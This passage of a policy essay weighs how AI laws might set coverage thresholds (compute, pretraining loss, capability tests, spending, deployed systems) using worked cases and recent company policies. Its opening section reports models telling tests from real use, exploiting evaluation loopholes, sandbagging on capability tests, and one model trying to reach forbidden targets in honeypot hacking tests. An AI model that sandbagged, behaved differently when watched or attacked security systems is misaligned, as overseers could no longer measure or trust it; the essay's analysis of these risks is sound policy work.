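All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In November 2026, METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a "honeypot", a planted temptation to misbehave.

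OpenAI used honeypots to test whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring unless the model detected the honeypots, which would make the result much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network.

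A model that recognises a test would lower its capability score only if it also held back, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, some models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead the developers to remove that skill. A legal threshold would also give high scores negative consequences, and descriptions of it would appear in later models' training data.

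OpenAI's policy is to test in ways that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Fine-tuning on similar tasks may help, since it rewards the model for performing as well as it can. A law would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the most deceptive models would have the best chance of escaping it.

Developers can also keep a model's test scores low on purpose, as Heim and Koessler feared. They need not tamper with the model, because a small token budget or a poorly built harness would be enough. To outsiders, this looks the same as ordinary incompetence.

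### Prediction error as a measure

Pretraining loss, the error that a base model makes when it predicts text, would avoid some of these problems. Testers can measure it without agent software, and it can still track improvement after models get better than people. It also falls when algorithms improve, so a loss threshold, unlike a compute threshold, could account for that progress. A law might cover any model whose loss on a secret sample of text is below a certain figure.

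When Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss record in December 2026, he pointed out that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning and that developers can game it.

A loss threshold would miss gains from add-ons for much the same reason that a compute threshold does, and those gains can be large. For example, all of the progress that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in mathematics over V3 came after V3's pretraining loss was fixed. Scaffolds and adapters also leave the base model's loss unchanged.

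A developer could game the measure by leaving most computer code out of pre-training, taking the measurement, and then teaching the model to program. Loss per token also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a regulator would have to measure loss per character instead. A secret and varied sample of text would make gaming harder, but a regulator still couldn't tell from one number whether a model was good at poetry or at designing pathogens. Loss seems more useful as a warning that a new model needs testing than as the legal line.

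### Stronger tests, margins and retesting

A legislature could follow OpenAI and require tests with the best add-ons available, but it would need to limit what counts as available. Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. A reasonable minimum would be the best agent software that the developer sells or uses itself, because the developer already knows about it. The testing budget could depend on the threat. OpenAI tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat scenario could get from the model, and a government's hackers can run a model for far longer than a lone novice can.

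Even a thorough test needs a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. METR's doubling time allows a rough calculation of how wide such a margin should be:

margin = 2^(months between tests ÷ 3.6)

With a test every six months, the margin is a factor of about 3.2. For a legal line at a time horizon of 100 hours, the alert would have to be at about 31 hours, only slightly above the 27 hours that the best public models have reached. With a test once a year, the margin is a factor of about 10, and those models would already have passed the alert. The calculation suits a product that its developer keeps replacing with stronger versions. It overstates the margin for a model whose weights stay the same, since METR's trend mostly reflects new models. A wide margin would also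 set off the alert for models that would never have reached the line.

The timing of the next test also matters. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Of the two, only the six-month rule would have required a retest of the model in the March and June example. A rule that applies only to new versions would not have, because the developer never changed the model. Google also draws on monitoring after release, and OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, but neither practice sets a deadline for retesting an old model.

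Retesting works much better when the developer still controls the model. If a hosted model crosses the line after release, the company can add filters, restrict some customers or withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled. The margin at release should therefore be wider for an open model, and the test should include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's does when it plans to release weights.

A law could also apply its duties before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later. In the meantime, it required extra monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This approach puts the burden of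 uncertainty on the company, which is in the best position to reduce it. But as tests get harder to build, companies will be able to rule out less, and the duties could spread to many harmless models.

### Who runs the test, and who decides?

With Astra, OpenAI wrote the capability definition, ran the tests, rated the model and then judged its own safeguards good enough for release. It took the rating seriously enough to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Still, few legislatures would let a company decide for itself whether a law applied to it.

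Outside testers are becoming more common. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

An outside evaluator's access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public can see it. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly gives the main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence in confidence, but the public would still have to take the regulator's word for it.

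The assessment also led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic had told investors, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, which requires progress to double its previous rate. In Anthropic's example, progress that used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute each year would have to reach about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

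Anthropic and Cotra disagreed even though they used the same definition. The disagreement needn't involve bad faith, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence. A dispute over whether a training run passed 10^26 operations would usually be much easier to settle. A capability law therefore has to name somebody who decides and give the company a way to appeal.

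A statute should also contain its own definition of the threshold. If it adopted each company's thresholds, the companies could move the legal line whenever they liked. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What a developer should have foreseen

Another approach is to require reasonable care, so a developer would have to find out whether its model could become dangerous with the add-ons people are likely to use. SB 1047's dropped clause also relied on what somebody could reasonably expect, and Google tries to assess the systems "that will likely be produced with the model".

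In the March and June example, a developer that tested its model properly in March would have done nothing wrong. Its duties would begin in June, when it learned, or should have learned, of the new agent software. The "should have" matters because a duty based only on actual knowledge would reward developers that avoided looking.

Such a duty covers new kinds of add-on without an amendment, but it is uncertain in the same way as the Analogue Act for drugs. After an accident, each side would hire experts to argue about what was foreseeable, and almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. The duty would work better alongside a fixed test than in place of one. Passing the test could count as good evidence of reasonable care until the next test was due, unless the company had learned of a reason to doubt the result.

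### The four cases under a capability line

A law could, for example, cover any model or system able to complete half of a secret set of simulated break-ins. Testers would test it with the best generally available add-ons, before release and every six months afterwards.

**Case A**, where the developer runs its own agent, becomes simple. The developer tests the agent with the same tools and for as many days as it runs in actual use. If the agent completes half the break-ins, the duties apply to the developer, even though the model took only 6×10^25 FLOP to train.

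In **Case B**, the first company has to test its open model with the kinds of fine-tuning that others are likely to try, and the second has to test the modified model it built. If only the modified model crosses the line, only the second company has the duties. Nobody has to check whether the added training was more than a third of the original. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the two companies spent roughly $56 million and $21 million on training, so both could afford serious tests.

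A capability line improves most on a compute count in **Case C**, the distilled student. It covers a student that has picked up the teacher's hacking ability but not a weak student of the same teacher. However, many models are trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP, and somebody has to notice this one. OpenAI's two-stage method could help. It starts with cheap automated tests and can follow up with expert trials and other costly work if the scores or other evidence warrant it. Google's quick checks also cover a model's provenance, and training on a much stronger model's answers would be a good reason to look closer.

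**Case D** needs two tests by different companies. The developer should test its model in standard teams, such as a hundred copies running on public software, because it has the expertise and can foresee that customers will build them. If a standard team crosses the line, the developer has the duties from the start, and it can limit what all its customers do.

The developer can't test a private design it has never seen, so only the customer can test the finished team of agents. It would be unreasonable to require testing from every business that uses a few agents to sort its email, but the duty makes sense for a customer that runs thousands of copies of a model on security work, particularly if the developer's own test came close to the legal line. That customer may never have tested an AI model and would probably have to hire somebody who has. It would also have to recognise that the duty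 applied to it, because nobody else may know the team exists.

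## Should the law cover developers or deployed systems instead?

Compute thresholds and capability tests apply to a model. But people use models inside larger systems, and some of the risks from AI companies don't involve any particular model. A law could instead put duties on every company that develops AI on a large scale, or on whoever assembles and runs a system, including its tools and agent software.

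### Regulating the company

The main case for regulating companies comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Dean Ball is the policy writer who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which their proposal would cover.)

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model is the wrong thing to regulate because a powerful AI product often combines several models with other software. What the product can do depends on that software and on how long it runs, as well as on training. OpenAI's small o1-mini, for example, almost certainly took too little compute to train for California's vetoed SB 1047 to cover it, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They also doubt that a hundred small models working in parallel are safer than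 one large model just because each took less compute to train.

Other risks come from how a company is run. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a capable agent without information about biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. The US approves drugs one product at a time, which works because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure anywhere in a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

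Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The total includes only spending on models meant to have broad, roughly human-level abilities, so the law wouldn't cover a bank for developing fraud-detection AI, however much it spent.

A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. The duty would be the same whether the company called the change a new model, an update or better agent software. This approach handles add-ons better than any compute count does, at least when the developer makes them. It also avoids rewarding a company for not looking too closely at what its models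 can do, as capability thresholds can.

Such a law would have helped in 2026. Most of Anthropic's Claude models that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 requires reports on new models only above that line. For other models, the statute only encourages developers to report critical incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company-wide duty would cover all of these models. It could also have required OpenAI to disclose what its models did to Hugging Face in July, even though nobody was hurt.

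California could get much of this benefit without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a halfway version in which a developer becomes subject to the law by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties then extend to everything the developer does.

### Lines drawn in dollars

SB 53's revenue test only narrows the law, because it limits the heavier duties to developers above the compute line that have more than $500 million in revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue test to avoid overburdening start-ups. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could therefore count as a "large" developer, while an independent one with billions in investment but no sales would not. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million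 to $1 billion in one year doesn't take on the heavier duties until the next.

The two thresholds in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), $5 million for one model and $100 million over 12 months, cover only computing costs. The bill values computing at market cloud prices, so a company can't get under either threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 operations and $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26.

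If computing becomes half as expensive, the same spending buys twice as many operations. A threshold set in dollars therefore allows more computing as chips improve, which keeps the number of covered companies small. It also lets companies develop more capable models without reaching the threshold, and better algorithms increase this effect.

The duties in Michigan's bill deal with add-ons more directly than California's do. A developer's safety tests would have to account for the possibility that someone will modify the model, run it with more computing power or use it to create another model. The developer would also have to explain how it decides whether to retest its model after combining it with other software. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in March 2026.

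The most elaborate test comes from Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the amended text of a ballot initiative submitted in December 2025. A company must have its main AI research site in California or at least 100 AI staff there. It must also meet two of these six measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI
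- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 AI staff worldwide

Finally, the developer must control a system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set. Until the commission sets one, a system would qualify if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, could pass three of five kinds of professional licensing exam, or could work alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. The size test is hard to evade because it uses two of six measures, and a company that keeps its training runs small will probably still have enough money and staff to qualify. But the California research requirement would exempt a developer that moved its laboratory to Nevada and kept fewer than 100 AI staff in California.

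### Small laboratories and split companies

A company without much money can develop a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their report for Governor Newsom that thresholds based on the developer are generally undesirable, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a capable model. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours of training for DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million, just above Michigan's threshold for a single model and far below its $100 million threshold for total spending. The extra training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1-Zero would have cost about $200,000.

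A few months before the Carnegie paper appeared, Weil and colleagues argued that the special challenges of these models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They are right about a model that helps a novice make a weapon, because the help is the same whoever trained the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about stolen algorithms, sabotage and what a company does with its models in private.

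They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers won't be enough. They "do not have any very good answer" for the other developers, though they suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. Ball made almost the same objection to compute thresholds in 2024, and setting the threshold in dollars instead of operations doesn't resolve it.

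*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a partial remedy in which the law has several triggers, any one of which is enough. One could concern general capabilities and others particular dangers, so a small company with a specialised biology model might be covered because of a particular danger. But someone would have to test that company's model, and the spending threshold was supposed to determine who is covered without such tests.

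Companies might also split up to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat nominally separate companies controlled by the same people as one company in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious.

California has not fully used these tools. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention their computing. Two subsidiaries could each perform 6×10^25 operations on the same model and argue that neither had used enough to qualify. New York's original RAISE Act handled this better because the State Senate's 2025 text defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". New York has since adopted California's language.

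None of this affects independent companies that each do part of the work for ordinary business reasons. A company that trains models and a customer that builds agents from them really are separate businesses, so combining their budgets would make little sense.

The opposite worry is that the law would cover large companies that do no frontier work. A revenue test alone would cover every big retailer and oil company, but none of these proposals relies on revenue alone. A spending test could still cover a company that wastes $2 billion on a mediocre general model. That seems tolerable if the law mostly requires reports, but less so if it also requires licences or permanent inspectors.

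California still has to decide which companies SB 53 will cover. Carnegie's November 2026 report on implementing the law, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists this among the first decisions the state must make. It also says California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. A law that covers developers suits that risk, because the research could happen entirely inside a developer's laboratory before the developer releases anything.

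Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December, would extend California's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

### Regulating the finished system

A rule covering deployed systems would address changes made after training, which a threshold based on training compute misses. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute thresholds are useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but they are not a way to govern what happens after training.

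Such a rule could be written in two ways. A system rule could cover any combination of model and software that has a dangerous ability. A use rule would cover certain tasks, such as hiring or lending, whatever the system's ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the trouble with use rules by Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. Companies would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or other services. The bill counted small decisions that led to a larger one, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. (Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted as a user, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.)

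Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a customer, who may be the one it deceives, will probably not notice and can't fix it.

### Who made the system?

Suppose one company rents out a model, a second sells agent software for testing network security, and a customer runs a hundred copies of the combined system as a team. The model with basic tools completes 30% of a set of simulated break-ins. The agent software raises this to 45%, and running the copies as a team raises it to 55%. If the legal threshold is 50%, the customer crossed it, but most of the ability came from the model and the agent software.

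Courts have dealt with similar problems in physical products. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled that companies that made pumps and valves for warships were not liable for harm from asbestos parts that other companies supplied. Under the ruling, a manufacturer is liable for harm from another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it played a substantial part in creating the harmful combination.

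A model supplier would have a weak case for comparing itself to the pump maker. Its model writes the commands and chooses the targets, so it will often contribute substantially to the harm. SB 53's clause on models combined with other software uses a similar test of contribution.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime law case, the US Supreme Court added a duty to warn. It applies when a product requires another part, the maker knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the maker has no reason to think users will realise this. This is a reasonable model for AI developers telling customers which combinations they have found to be risky.

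European law puts more weight on who made the last important change. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. A company that adapts a general system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider must usually give that company the information it needs. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

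The European approach, read literally, might make the customer in the example responsible because the customer made the last change. But the customer is probably the least able of the three to test the result. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers duties for companies that modify models, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. It warns that lawmakers would need criteria to limit these duties to changes likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

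One criterion could be a tested limit, like the maximum load on a crane. The model company would test its model with common agent software, and the agent company would test its product with the largest team it supports. A customer that stayed within those limits would have no duties. A seller whose software needs only a connection to a model would bear most of the responsibility, much as the seller of a nearly complete gun kit does after *VanDerStok*. This would be less useful when customers write the agent software themselves, which is often easy.

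### Open models

If a model's weights are public, no supplier can monitor its use or cut anybody off. A system rule would still apply to a person who runs the model on private hardware, but a regulator might not learn about the system until it caused harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

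The only good time to apply a developer rule is before release. The California initiative would not regulate open-weight systems themselves, but it would require a covered company to assess the risks before publishing the weights. The assessment could include the add-ons that people are likely to try, but somebody could still invent a better one a year later.

### The four cases under both designs

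For example, a developer rule could use Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, and a system rule could cover whoever controls a system that can complete half of the simulated break-ins.

| Case | Does the developer rule apply? | Who has duties under the system rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A: developer's own agent | Yes, if the company spends enough | The developer |
| B: modified open model | Only to a company with a large enough budget of its own | Whoever builds the modified model into a capable system |
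| C: distilled student | Yes, if a large developer made the student | Whoever builds a capable system around the student |
| D: customer's team of copies | Not to the customer | The customer |

Both designs work well in Case A because the same company makes the model and the agent. A system rule also covers small companies. The model cost about $42 million to train at 2024 prices, so a company far below the spending line could have built it.

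In Case B, the two companies together spent about $77 million on training, which is below Michigan's $100 million threshold and far below the $1 billion one. The developer rule therefore applies only if one of them also has much larger projects. The system rule applies to the modified model once somebody turns it into a capable system, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded the model.

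The developer rule handles one version of Case C very well. A large developer can't escape the rule by training a huge teacher in private and selling only the student, because its duties cover both models. But a small company that distils somebody else's model for $3.5 million falls below even Michigan's $5 million line for a single model. A system rule could apply to that student's users, but each of them might have to find out separately what the student can do.

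The developer rule doesn't cover the customer in Case D, because the customer spends nothing on developing models and Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition doesn't count money spent on running them. If the supplier is a covered developer, the law could require it to look for suspicious accounts. But the customer could rent a third of the copies from each of three suppliers, so that none of them saw the whole team, or use an open model and have no supplier.

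A rule on deployed systems would cover this customer, but the regulator would have to find it among many harmless ones. Suppose 50,000 customers each run at least 1,000 copies with software they wrote themselves, and five of these customers can break into well-protected networks. If every customer must pay $5,000 for a first check, the total is $250 million, or $50 million for each dangerous customer. Some customers would reasonably respond by running fewer copies or none.

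Limiting the duty to customers who do security work might reduce the number to 500 and the cost to $2.5 million. That is much easier to justify, but it depends on customers honestly reporting what their teams are for, and a customer planning a break-in could claim that its thousand copies were sorting invoices.
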